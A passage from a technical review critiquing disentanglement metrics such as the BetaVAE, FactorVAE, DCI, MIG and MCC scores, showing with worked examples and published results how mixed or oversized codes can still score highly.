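The figures for small codes are somewhat too low because the shares within a dimension add up to 1. A dimension with a large share of one factor can have only a small share of another, so two factors have the same winner less often than they would if the winners were drawn independently. With two factors and two dimensions, assuming independence gives a chance of one half that the winners differ, but they always differ unless there is a tie.

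The last column shows that the score is not purely spurious. Among a thousand random mixtures, the best one for each factor depends almost entirely on that factor. But only about 19 in 1,000 dimensions take more than nine tenths of their variance from a single factor. A high score for a random code of this size therefore reflects a few good dimensions, much as in the second constructed code, whatever the other 98% encode.

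Adding dimensions can lower the score. The three nearly identical sums from earlier have a perfect FactorVAE score, but adding $z_1 + z_2$ as a fourth dimension lowers it to 2/3, because the new dimension has the largest share of both position and size. Any dimension can be surpassed in this way unless it is completely clean.

These results assume large batches. In practice, batch noise lowers the scores, as it did for the three-factor rotation. The effect is tiny for the thousand-dimensional code in the table, because when noise changes which dimension has the lowest variance, the new one is nearly always dominated by the same factor. Noise matters much more when some factors have weak effects. Suppose orientation accounts for at most 5% of the variance in any dimension. Fixing it lowers that dimension's variance from 1 to 0.95 at most, while the variance of a Gaussian dimension typically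 fluctuates by about 0.18 in batches of 64. The vote for orientation is then close to random, however many dimensions the code has.

### Why size also helps the BetaVAE score

The study gives the same explanation for the BetaVAE score, that it needs one lucky dimension per factor. This condition is stricter than necessary because, under the nearest-point rule, the average difference vectors only need to be distinct.

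A larger code helps because it gives the classifier more inputs. With five factors, the classifier has 55 parameters for a ten-dimensional code and 5,005 for a thousand-dimensional one. An added dimension cannot lower the accuracy of the best possible linear classifier, which can give it a weight of zero, and it may help separate two factors whose difference vectors used to overlap. A fitted classifier can do slightly worse than the best possible one because it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. In the standard set-up of Locatello and colleagues, it trains on 10,000 batches, only about twice its number of parameters for the larger code. But it is tested on new batches, where those patterns don't help, so they cannot explain a high score.

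Researchers have seen a similar advantage when a classifier predicts the values of the factors directly. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) trained autoencoders of different sizes on pictures of a robot arm and rated how easily small networks could predict the factors from each code. The rating was 0.72 for ten dimensions, 0.90 for a hundred and 0.93 for five hundred. They consider this unsurprising, since a linear predictor has more parameters on a larger input, and propose reporting the number of factors divided by the number of dimensions alongside any other result. For five factors in a thousand dimensions this ratio would be 0.005, from which readers could at least see that the scores may be partly due to the code's size.

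A large code does not guarantee a high score, though. In the original β-VAE paper, raw pixels scored only about 46%, with chance at 25%, even though a 64-by-64-pixel image is a code with 4,096 dimensions. A single pixel is a poor indicator of any factor, and the classifier in that paper may have needed more training to combine so many weak signals.

### An untrained network against a trained one

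A randomly initialised network has learned nothing about position or size, so a measure of what training achieved should give it a low score. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* tested one with a thousand dimensions on 2D Shapes, counting all five factors, so guessing would score 20%. It compared this network with a trained ten-dimensional DIP-VAE-II, a VAE with an extra penalty on correlations between the dimensions of its code. The last row below applies the formulas for missing factors to a code that copies three of the five factors perfectly and omits the other two, and is not from the study.

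| Code | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, 1,000 dimensions | 82.7% | 61.4% |
| Trained DIP-VAE-II, 10 dimensions | 81.5% | 58.6% |
| Perfect copy of three factors (calculated) | 80% | 60% |

The untrained network's lead is too small to be meaningful, since the scores of DIP-VAE-II vary by about 5 and 8 points between training runs. DIP-VAE-II was also the weakest trained model in the study's comparison on these pictures, so the result does not show that an untrained network matches the best trained models. However, a reader who sees scores of 82% and 60% cannot tell whether the code comes from a trained model, random weights, or a flawless copy of three factors.

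The first and last rows may be close by coincidence, but a plausible explanation is that rotation changes relatively few pixels. If random weights preserve such differences, fixing either position coordinate or the size clearly affects some dimensions, while the effect of fixing orientation or shape is lost in the batch noise. The FactorVAE score would then be about 3/5. The BetaVAE classifier could also identify the two weak factors by elimination and guess between them, which would give a score of about 4/5.

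Random weights can preserve this much because the output of an untrained network is still a function of the picture, so two pictures that share a position tend to produce more similar outputs than two that don't. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) recounts an earlier finding that random image filters, combined with a few fixed processing steps, can work almost as well as learned ones in a small network. In the paper's own larger network, performance on photographs fell to near chance once three or more layers were random. The contrastive study describes an encoder with six layers, but white shapes on a black background are a far easier case than photographs.

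The test changes both training and size, so it doesn't show how much of the 82.7% is due to size. Testing an untrained ten-dimensional network on the same five factors would show this. The closest substitute is in the original β-VAE paper, where an untrained VAE with a much smaller code scored 44% on four factors. When scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the VAE scores about 0.26 and the thousand-dimensional network scores 0.78. The two tests also use different networks and classifiers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that size matters a great deal.

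### Choosing a baseline

To see what training contributed, one should therefore compare the trained network's score with that of an untrained network with the same architecture and number of dimensions. For DIP-VAE-II, this would be its own ten-dimensional network before training, and training may well have improved the score. The original β-VAE paper includes such a comparison, and both the plain VAE and β-VAE scored well above the untrained network.

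Joshi and colleagues' checklist for reporting such measures includes a baseline score from a random or constant encoder of equal size. Their random encoder ignores the picture and outputs noise. This baseline reveals flaws in some other measures, but it would not reveal the problem with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. With five factors, noise scores about 20% on both, whether it has ten dimensions or a thousand, because nothing in it depends on the fixed factor. An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat because its output does depend on the picture.

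The same distinction appears in work on language models. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, each of which ideally stands for one concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to trained language models and to copies with random weights. A common automatic rating of how well each number can be explained was often similar for both. The rating fell to near chance when they fed the model fresh noise in place of each word, so it would have looked sound if that had been the only control. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models than for large ones.

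In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, keeping the number of dimensions the same. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A difference in the number of dimensions can't explain this small gap, though it might in the comparison with DIP-VAE-II.

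## Models trained on the standard image datasets

Mixed codes with perfect scores matter little in practice unless training produces them. This is hard to check because nobody knows exactly how a trained network's dimensions depend on the factors, whereas the formula for a constructed code gives the weights directly. Researchers usually check trained networks with a second measure, which has its own faults.

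### Perfect scores in a benchmark

*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* lists results for a range of methods on five datasets. BetaVAE scores at or near 100% are common on two of them, Cars3D and Shapes3D. Cars3D has three factors, as it shows 183 cars from 24 directions and 4 heights. Shapes3D shows a coloured object in a coloured room and has six factors.

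The study also reports MIG and DCI disentanglement (DCI). MIG measures how much more informative the best dimension for each factor is than the second best, averaged over factors. DCI is high when each dimension helps to predict only one factor. The table shows a selection of the results, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Model | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score | MIG | DCI |
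|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | AnnealedVAE | 100.0 | 85.0 | 7.6 | 18.5 |
| Cars3D | β-VAE | 100.0 | 89.3 | 11.7 | 38.7 |
| Cars3D | SlowVAE | 100.0 | 90.4 | 15.4 | 48.0 |
| Shapes3D | DIP-VAE-II | 99.6 | 94.9 | 22.1 | 49.8 |
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | 100.0 | 92.4 | 37.8 | 77.3 |
| Shapes3D | SlowVAE | 100.0 | 97.3 | 64.4 | 82.6 |
| Shapes3D | Ada-GVAE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 94.6 |

On Cars3D, the BetaVAE score is 100.0 with a standard deviation of 0.0 in all nine rows of the full table, so it doesn't distinguish the methods. FactorVAE scores range from 85.0 to 95.8, MIG from 3.8 to 15.5, and DCI from 15.8 to 48.5.

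With three factors, a code gets a DCI of 37 if every dimension is equally useful for predicting two of them and useless for the third. It gets 19, about the value for AnnealedVAE, if 65% of every dimension's usefulness is for predicting one factor and the rest is split evenly between the other two. If DCI is even roughly right, the models with these DCI values have mixed codes despite their perfect BetaVAE scores.

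A perfect score is probably easy to get on Cars3D because the classifier has only three factors to tell apart and can identify one of them by elimination. But a missing factor is unlikely to fully explain the perfect scores, because an otherwise disentangled code that ignored one of the three factors would have a FactorVAE score of only about 67%.

The most useful comparison in the table is between DIP-VAE-II and Ada-GVAE on Shapes3D. Ada-GVAE is a VAE that trains on pairs of pictures that share some of their factors. Its DCI of 94.6 is what one would expect if about 98% of each dimension's usefulness were for a single factor, so its perfect BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores look deserved. DIP-VAE-II has a DCI of 49.8. With six factors, dimensions equally useful for two factors would give a DCI of 61, and dimensions equally useful for three would give 39. Yet DIP-VAE-II's BetaVAE score is only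 0.4 points lower than Ada-GVAE's, and its FactorVAE score is only about 5 points lower.

Small differences in this table mean little because some of the rows come from different papers and the VAE results for Cars3D come from each method's best configuration.

Some datasets produce lower scores. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, no method has a BetaVAE score above 36%. On 2D Shapes, with all five factors counted, β-VAE has a BetaVAE score of 82% and a FactorVAE score of 66%, DIP-VAE-I has 83% and 59%, and AnnealedVAE has 87% and 60%. These scores are close to those of a disentangled representation that omits two factors, so missing factors may explain them just as well as entanglement does.

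### What a gap between measures can prove

A low MIG alongside a perfect BetaVAE or FactorVAE score is weak evidence of entanglement, because MIG also falls when several dimensions encode the same factor and nothing else. The contrastive study gives the extreme case of a thousand-dimensional code in which half the dimensions copy one factor and half copy another. MIG is 0 because the two dimensions most informative about each factor are equally informative. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are both 100%, which is correct as a measure of modularity because each dimension encodes only one factor.

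Something similar may hold for Cars3D. A model can hardly encode the identity of 183 cars in one dimension, so even a perfectly modular code would probably spread it over several and have a low MIG.

Locatello and colleagues found two models trained on Shapes3D whose images looked about equally disentangled when one dimension was varied at a time. The first model scored higher on MIG (66 to 33), but the second scored higher on DCI (94 to 77). Ada-GVAE's MIG of 56 is therefore no reason to doubt its perfect scores.

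DCI is better evidence because it is meant to measure modularity. If a code has a DCI of 50 and a BetaVAE score of 100%, the two scores can't both be accurate ratings of its modularity. But the DCI score could be the inaccurate one, because it depends on a second model, usually a set of decision trees, trained to predict the factors from the code.

On Cars3D, a low DCI score may not mean that a representation is mixed. Different cars at the same elevation setting don't look equally elevated, so a dimension that encodes apparent elevation also helps to identify the car. The trees may then use it for both factors, which lowers DCI. The contrastive study explains the low DCI of a large network this way, after cutting its code down to nine dimensions, but says the explanation doesn't apply to the VAEs because they kept everything they had learned. It seems likely to apply to them too, since ten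 dimensions have hardly more room for 183 cars than nine. The Shapes3D comparison is therefore stronger evidence that trained models can be noticeably mixed and still score close to 100%.

### Agreement across thousands of models

The absolute values of the two scores would matter less if the scores ranked models much as other measures do. Locatello and colleagues compared rankings across more than 12,000 models in their first study and more than 14,000 in their second.

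| Datasets | Agreement between most measures |
|---|---|
| 2D Shapes, and its versions with coloured shapes or with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as background | Strong |
| 2D Shapes with a noisy background, Cars3D, SmallNORB (toys), Shapes3D, MPI3D (a robot arm) | Mild |

Modularity and, to a lesser degree, the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) correlated poorly with the other measures. The most strongly correlated pairs were the BetaVAE score with the FactorVAE score, and MIG with DCI.

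These pairs don't match the properties the measures are meant to capture. MIG concerns compactness and DCI disentanglement concerns modularity, yet MIG agreed better with DCI disentanglement than the FactorVAE score did. Locatello and colleagues attribute part of this to how the two measures are computed. Both estimate how strongly each dimension relates to each factor, then summarise the resulting table in different ways. When they applied both summaries to the same table, MIG agreed less with DCI disentanglement and more with DCI's separate rating of compactness.

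IRS is an exception. It changes factors and identifies dimensions that don't respond, whereas the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores fix a factor. The two approaches are equivalent in theory when the factors are independent, but IRS did not correlate strongly with those scores. Locatello and colleagues suspect that this is because of how IRS is computed.

Another of their experiments tested how well results on one measure carry over to another. They took the training configuration that did best on one measure, retrained it from a new random start, and compared it with a randomly chosen configuration. It did at least as well 82% of the time on the same measure and dataset, but 62% of the time, not far above chance, when they scored the same models with a different measure. These percentages are averages over all the measures, so they aren't specific to the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores.

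Even strong agreement would not show that the scores detect mixing. A model that loses orientation and shape does badly on nearly every measure, so the rankings could be similar just because some models lose more factors than others. This may be why agreement was strongest on versions of 2D Shapes, where models often lose factors.

The 2022 review that devised the neighbour-mixing code ran a smaller comparison with more varied models. It trained β-VAE on Cars3D and SmallNORB with 36 settings, combining six values of β from 0.001 to 100 with six code sizes from 2 to 64 dimensions, and ranked the 36 models by each measure. Correlations between the rankings were often weak and sometimes negative, so researchers tuning β-VAE with different measures would have chosen different models, even where the measures target the same property. The review did not conclude which measure was right, because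 the true relation between factors and dimensions was unknown.

### Training on correlated factors

Another approach is to train models under conditions where mixing is likely and check whether the scores detect it. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) did this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, using factors that tend to vary together. In their motivating example, tall people tend to have long feet, so a model might learn a single "size" dimension instead of separate dimensions for body height and foot length.

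If the factors are correlated but the training penalty assumes independent dimensions, a VAE can provably match the data distribution perfectly only if its code is entangled.

The experiments used pairs of factors in Shapes3D, 2D Shapes and MPI3D, and controlled how strongly the two factors were correlated. In one version of Shapes3D, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. At the strongest setting, the paper's formula implies a correlation of about 0.77. In total, 2,880 models were trained without labels, using six VAE methods.

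When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, the Shapes3D models typically had two dimensions that each encoded both factors. Along one dimension, size and angle increased together, following the correlation, while along the other, one increased as the other decreased. These dimensions are roughly the sum and the difference of the two factors, which amounts to a rotation.

Träuble and colleagues confirmed this with a pairwise entanglement score, which rates how strongly two factors are tied to the same dimensions. The score for size and viewing angle averaged 0.38 when the two were most strongly correlated and 0.08 when they were uncorrelated. The median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. Replacing the two mixed dimensions with the predictions of a linear regression fitted to only 100 labelled pictures reduced the 0.38 to 0.17. The mixing in these models was therefore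 largely linear, so the rotation examples are relevant to trained models.

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores did not reveal the entanglement. Like the other standard measures, they showed no clear trend as the correlation between the two factors grew, whether the test images had correlated or independent factors. Träuble and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging, since one entangled pair can have little effect on a score averaged over several disentangled factors. When they scored only the two correlated factors, DCI tracked the entanglement, but the other measures still showed little or no trend. Averaging can therefore explain why DCI did not show the entanglement at first, but not why the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores did not show it even for the two factors alone.

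They add that this is expected to some degree, because both scores would be perfect for the true factors even when those factors are correlated. The BetaVAE score would also be perfect for a linear transformation of the factors.

The restriction to the BetaVAE score in the second half of that remark depends on the test pictures. With independent test factors, the FactorVAE score is also perfect for any rotation of two factors by less than 45 degrees. With correlated ones it is stricter. If the two factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the overall variances of the rotated dimensions are

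$$1 + \rho\sin 2\theta \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \rho\sin 2\theta.$$

The FactorVAE score divides each dimension's variance by its variance over the whole dataset. The first dimension has the larger overall variance because it follows the correlation, so the division favours it in every vote. The votes for the two factors go to different dimensions only while $\tan 2\theta < 1/\rho$, where $\theta$ is the rotation angle and $\rho$ is the correlation between the factors. At a correlation of 0.77, the first dimension gets the votes for both factors beyond about 26 degrees. The BetaVAE score does not divide by these variances and stays perfect up to 45 degrees.

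An exactly equal mix of the two factors would halve both scores for the pair. On all six factors of Shapes3D, it would lower an otherwise perfect score only to 83%, and ordinary variation between training runs could hide that drop. The drop should have been obvious when only the pair was scored, but the trend was weak there too. This suggests that most of the mixes were unequal, though Träuble and colleagues don't report the angles.

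The same study trained Ada-GVAE, which learns from pairs of images, on correlated data. Its DCI score was often perfect, however strong the correlation was. A reader with only the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores might have missed how much the paired images helped.

### Two papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still report both scores but differ in how much weight they give them. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) introduces SCFM, an image generator that also learns a code, and evaluates it with the FactorVAE score and DCI. The table shows part of its comparison, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. DisDiff, FDAE and EncDiff are diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

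| Dataset | Model | FactorVAE score | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | DisDiff | 97.6 | 23.2 |
| Cars3D | SCFM, β-TCVAE version | 97.7 | 35.7 |
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | 88.3 | 62.4 |
| Shapes3D | SCFM, β-VAE version | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| Shapes3D | FDAE | 99.8 | 76.2 |
| Shapes3D | EncDiff | 99.9 | 95.2 |

SCFM has the best FactorVAE score on Cars3D, but it leads DisDiff by only 0.1 points, and the standard deviations are about 2 to 3 points. On Shapes3D, the FactorVAE scores of FDAE and EncDiff are also 0.1 points apart, while their DCI scores differ by 19. The β-VAE version of SCFM is behind the ordinary β-VAE on the FactorVAE score but ahead on DCI. The paper's conclusion that SCFM is competitive doesn't depend on the FactorVAE score alone, and most of the measured difference between the models is in DCI.

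DCI values are hard to compare between papers. For β-VAE on Cars3D, this paper lists a FactorVAE score of 88.7 and a DCI of 21.8, while the contrastive study lists a similar FactorVAE score, 89.3, but a DCI of 38.7. The contrastive study used the best configuration, which may explain some of the difference.

*L-VAE* (Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural, 2025) relies much more heavily on the two scores. Its model is a β-VAE that learns the weight of its training penalty instead of having the user set it. The six measures reported are the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores for modularity, MIG and a similar measure called SAP for compactness, a separate score for explicitness, and IRS, which *L-VAE* describes as covering both modularity and explicitness. The paper does not report DCI.

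They conclude that L-VAE is better on modularity for 2D Shapes and MPI3D and on par for two other datasets, Falcor3D (a living room under changing light) and Isaac3D (a robot arm in a kitchen). This rests on the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores alone:

| Dataset | L-VAE: BetaVAE, FactorVAE | Best other model: BetaVAE, FactorVAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2D Shapes | 97, 77 | 97, 74 |
| MPI3D | 71, 46 | 70, 44 |
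| Falcor3D | 88, 47 | 92, 61 |
| Isaac3D | 76, 61 | 78, 52 |

The last column takes the best value for each score separately, so on MPI3D the two numbers come from different models. Even if both scores measured modularity, the evidence for L-VAE would be weak. On 2D Shapes, L-VAE ties with β-VAE on one score and leads by 3 points on the other, but the results don't include the spread between runs. In the contrastive study's table, β-VAE's FactorVAE score on the same dataset has a standard deviation of 9 points. On Falcor3D, the result described as "on par" is a deficit of 14 points. The IRS results are also inconclusive, since L-VAE scores highest on 2D Shapes but trails another model, σ-VAE, by 44 to 32 on MPI3D.

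Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues say a model should be tested on three separate properties, and they cite the same 2022 review that introduced the neighbour-mixing code. But that review doesn't classify either the BetaVAE or the FactorVAE score as a measure of modularity. A higher score doesn't show that one trained model is more modular than another, because a model can also score higher by retaining a factor that the other model lost.

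The 2D Shapes results could easily reflect lost factors. A code that copies four of the five factors perfectly and ignores the fifth has a BetaVAE score of 100% and a FactorVAE score of 80%, or 75% after rescaling so that chance is 0. L-VAE (97% and 77%) and β-VAE (97% and 74%) both score close to this. Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues trained at least 120 versions of each model and used the BetaVAE score to choose which to report. This would not have filtered out such a code.

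## How other measures score the same codes, and what interpretability requires

Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues used the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores to measure modularity, but researchers who work on identifiability mostly use other measures. Joshi and colleagues found 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA or on causal representation learning, which allows the factors to influence each other. Of these, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine used R² and two used DCI. For the code that rotates two factors by 40 degrees, these three measures and MIG give values from 0.02 to 1, because they measure different things.

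### Four measures on the rotated code

Assume again that the factors are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. R² is the share of a factor's variance that one can predict from the whole code. One fits a linear regression, often called a linear probe, that predicts factor $k$ from all D dimensions. With $\hat z_k$ for the prediction,

$$R^2_k = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z_k - \hat z_k)}{\operatorname{Var}(z_k)},$$

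and the reported figure is usually the average over factors. For the 40-degree code, the probe can predict position as $0.77\,c_1 - 0.64\,c_2$ and size as $0.64\,c_1 + 0.77\,c_2$. Both predictions are exact, so R² is 1.

MCC pairs each factor with a dimension of its own and averages the absolute correlations, using whichever pairing $\pi$ gives the highest average:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\operatorname{corr}\left(z_k, c_{\pi(k)}\right)\right|.$$

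Position has a correlation of 0.77 with $c_1$, and size has the same correlation with $c_2$, so MCC is 0.77. This is a low score, because no rotation of two independent factors has an MCC below 0.71.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced DCI disentanglement. They train one regression per factor and record how important each dimension was for it. If $g_{ij}$ is the importance of dimension $i$ for factor $j$, then

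$$P_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_k g_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad \text{DCI} = \sum_i \rho_i D_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of all importance that belongs to dimension $i$. $D_i$ is 1 if the dimension matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. If importance is the squared weight in the two predictions above, $c_1$ has an importance of 0.59 for position and 0.41 for size, and DCI is about 0.02. Eastwood and Williams use the absolute weight for linear regressions, which gives less than 0.01.

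MIG, the gap between the two most informative dimensions for each factor, uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One divides each gap by the factor's entropy $H$:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \frac{I(c_{(1)}; z_k) - I(c_{(2)}; z_k)}{H(z_k)}.$$

Here $c_{(1)}$ and $c_{(2)}$ are the two most informative dimensions for factor $k$. Two Gaussian variables with correlation $r$ share $-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)$ nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. Position shares 0.442 nats with $c_1$ and 0.267 with $c_2$, a gap of about 0.18. Sorted into 20 equally likely bins, position has an entropy of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, which would be the gap if one dimension copied position and the others had no information about it. Dividing the actual gap by this entropy gives a MIG of about 0.06.

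The table adds some codes from earlier sections. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE columns assume large batches.

| Code | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | R² | MCC | DCI, squared weights | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of two factors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation by 40° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Rotation by 45° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Three nearly identical sums | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
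| $(2z_1 - z_2 - z_3,\; 2z_2 - z_1 - z_3,\; 2z_3 - z_1 - z_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

(In the last row the regression weights are not unique, because the three dimensions add up to zero. The DCI value uses the smallest weights that fit.)

The three nearly identical sums have a much higher DCI than the 40-degree rotation, even though they are close to one number written three times. This is because DCI depends on how a regression uses a dimension, which can differ from what the dimension contains. Isolating position from three similar sums requires a large positive weight on $c_1$ and negative weights on the other two. So $c_1$ counts as important mainly for position, although it contains just as much orientation. Using the absolute values of the weights lowers DCI to 0.07.

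### Two different claims

R² tests only the weaker claim about the 40-degree code, that a linear map can recover the factors. The other three measures also depend on whether each dimension encodes one factor. Recent work on identifiability tests the two claims separately. For example, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC to measure how well single factors are recovered and R² to measure how well a whole group of them is recovered.

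In trained models, the gap between R² and MCC can be very large. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained several methods on realistic simulated pictures of a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light refracting. Contrastive learning had an average R² of 0.97 but an average MCC of only 0.43. Sufficient Change, a method meant to recover single factors, had a higher MCC, but still only 0.58, and an R² of 0.91. A network trained on the true factor values reached 0.99 on both measures, so the pictures contained enough information to recover the individual factors.

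Chen and colleagues allow a nonlinear regression when computing these R² values, so an R² of 0.97 shows that the information is in the code, but perhaps not that a linear probe could extract it. MCC uses ordinary correlations here, so it also penalises a dimension that follows a single factor nonlinearly.

### In defence of linear mixing

The mixing may not matter if a linear map can undo it. When a two-dimensional code is an exact linear mix of two factors, three labelled pictures are normally enough to solve for position, because there are two weights and a constant to find. A ten-dimensional code needs eleven. Real codes are noisier, but Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled pictures to remove more than half of the measured entanglement between two factors.

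Some purposes don't require undoing the mixing. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) discuss estimating the effect of a treatment when one has to adjust for variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome. If position and size were those variables, one could adjust for $c_1$ and $c_2$ together instead, because the pair contains the same information. Yao and colleagues point out that variables in such a set can stay entangled as long as the mixing is invertible.

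Eastwood and Williams note that if the factors' distribution is unchanged by rotation and the data depend on a linear combination of the factors, no model can recover them except up to a rotation. They conclude that their measure of recoverable information remains valid in this case but that DCI disentanglement does not, because it then depends on an arbitrary angle.

I find this defence convincing for anyone who only feeds the code to another model.

 

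A person can read the code one dimension at a time, or vary one dimension and watch the picture change, only if the axes line up with the factors. In the 40-degree code, raising $c_1$ by 1 while holding $c_2$ fixed moves the heart 0.77 standard deviations to the right and also increases its size by 0.64 standard deviations. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) add in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* that if a factor may sit in any group of dimensions, finding it requires searching through exponentially many groups.

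A probe fixes this only for factors that someone has labelled. Eastwood and Williams considered rotating each code into its best alignment before scoring, but decided against it because the models they want to evaluate won't have the factor values in use. Without labels, one can still compute MCC between the codes from two training runs, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes. A low value suggests that the axes are arbitrary, but a high value is less informative because both runs may have learned the same mixture.

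### What follows from a perfect score

A perfect BetaVAE or FactorVAE score establishes neither claim. From the last code in the table, a linear map recovers only two thirds of each factor's variance, and the loss can be larger. Take four factors and the code

$$\begin{aligned} c_1 &= z_1 + 0.71\,z_2 - 0.71\,z_4 \\ c_2 &= 0.71\,z_1 + z_2 + 0.71\,z_3 \\ c_3 &= 0.71\,z_2 + z_3 + 0.71\,z_4 \\ c_4 &= -0.71\,z_1 + 0.71\,z_3 + z_4. \end{aligned}$$

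This code contains only two independent numbers, because $c_2$ is $0.71\,(c_1 + c_3)$ and $c_4$ is $0.71\,(c_3 - c_1)$. R² is 0.5 for every factor. But each factor has a share of 0.5 in its own dimension and at most 0.25 in any other, so the FactorVAE score is 1 in large batches and about 0.95 in batches of 64. The four average difference vectors are distinct, so the BetaVAE score is also 1 in large batches.

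### Faults in DCI

Replacing the two scores with DCI would fix the problem with rotation, but DCI has problems of its own. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give an example with two factors and two dimensions. The first dimension has importances of 1 and 0 for the two factors, and the second has importances of 0.01 and 0.09. DCI is 0.957 because nearly all the weight in the average belongs to the first dimension, which is important for only one factor. The mixing in this example is fairly mild, since nine tenths of the second dimension's importance is for one factor. The main problem the high score hides is that the code hardly captures the second factor.

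In their example of the opposite error, each dimension has 80% of its importance for one of eleven factors and 2% for each of the other ten, but DCI is only 0.6. With two factors, an 80–20 split gives a DCI of 0.28. The same DCI value can therefore mean different amounts of mixing on datasets with different numbers of factors.

The DCI score also depends on the choice of regression. In Eastwood and Williams's own experiment on pictures of a teapot, the PCA code scored 0.29 with a linear regression and 0.50 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The β-VAE code scored 0.66 with the linear regression and 0.90 with the random forest.

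Joshi and colleagues found that DCI also rises with the size of the code. When they mixed five factors linearly into one and a half times as many dimensions as factors, DCI was about 0.42. With ten times as many, it was about 0.80, although the code was still a dense linear mix. A likely reason is that many random mixtures will include a few that depend almost entirely on one factor, which also helps large codes on the FactorVAE score. A regression can put most of its weight on those few.

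### Faults in MCC and MIG

MCC has trouble with correlated factors. Consider the code $(z_1 + 0.5z_2,\; 0.5z_1 + z_2)$, and let ρ be the correlation between the factors. By the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, both matched correlations are

$$\frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}.$$

By this formula, the MCC is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 at ρ = 0.9, with the same weights. Joshi and colleagues state that, in general, MCC approaches 1 for entangled codes as the correlation becomes extreme. Yao and colleagues make the stronger claim that a linear mix of causally related factors has an MCC of 1, but the formula gives 1 only in the limit.

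The general result also has an exception that matters in practice. If the two dimensions are exactly the sum and the difference of the factors, MCC is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}\right),$$

which falls from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.64 at ρ = 0.77 and approaches 0.5. Träuble and colleagues found roughly this kind of mixing in models trained on correlated data. So MCC can err in either direction when factors are correlated, depending on the signs of the weights.

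R² has a related weakness when variables are correlated. If large hearts tend to be on the right, a code that contains only position partly predicts size. Yao and colleagues trained a model to isolate one of three causally related variables. Its code had an R² of 0.998 for that variable, but also 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two. Yao and colleagues describe R² as a measure of predictability, not identifiability.

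The paper by Joshi and colleagues contradicts itself about which measure overlooks lost factors. According to an early caption, DCI is the measure that stays perfect when a code drops nine of ten factors, and a proof in the appendix supports this. In the experiments, however, DCI fell steadily as the code lost factors, while MCC stayed at 1 even when only one factor was left. The experimental results are more reliable here. MCC stays at 1 because the paper's version averages only over matched pairs, and a one-dimensional code has only one pair.

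The proof assumes that a lost factor adds no importance to any dimension. But many implementations scale the importances to sum to 1 for every factor, even a lost one. If a lost factor's importance is spread evenly across the dimensions, a code that copies nine of ten factors has a DCI of 0.86, and a code that copies only one has a DCI of 0. This would explain the decline, though the paper gives no reason for it.

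MCC can also be high for pure noise if there are few samples. Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for a code that was unrelated to the factors and had half as many dimensions as there were samples. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, which their study leaves out, stay at chance for noise.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues conclude that MIG passes both of their tests. But they test MIG against compactness, and a compact code can still mix several factors in one dimension. Suppose position and size have 20 possible values each, and a single dimension encodes the 400 combinations as the numbers 0 to 399, so that it determines both factors. If no other dimension carries information about either factor, MIG is 1, provided the mutual information is estimated finely enough to distinguish all 400 values.

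### Shared dimensions and hidden combinations

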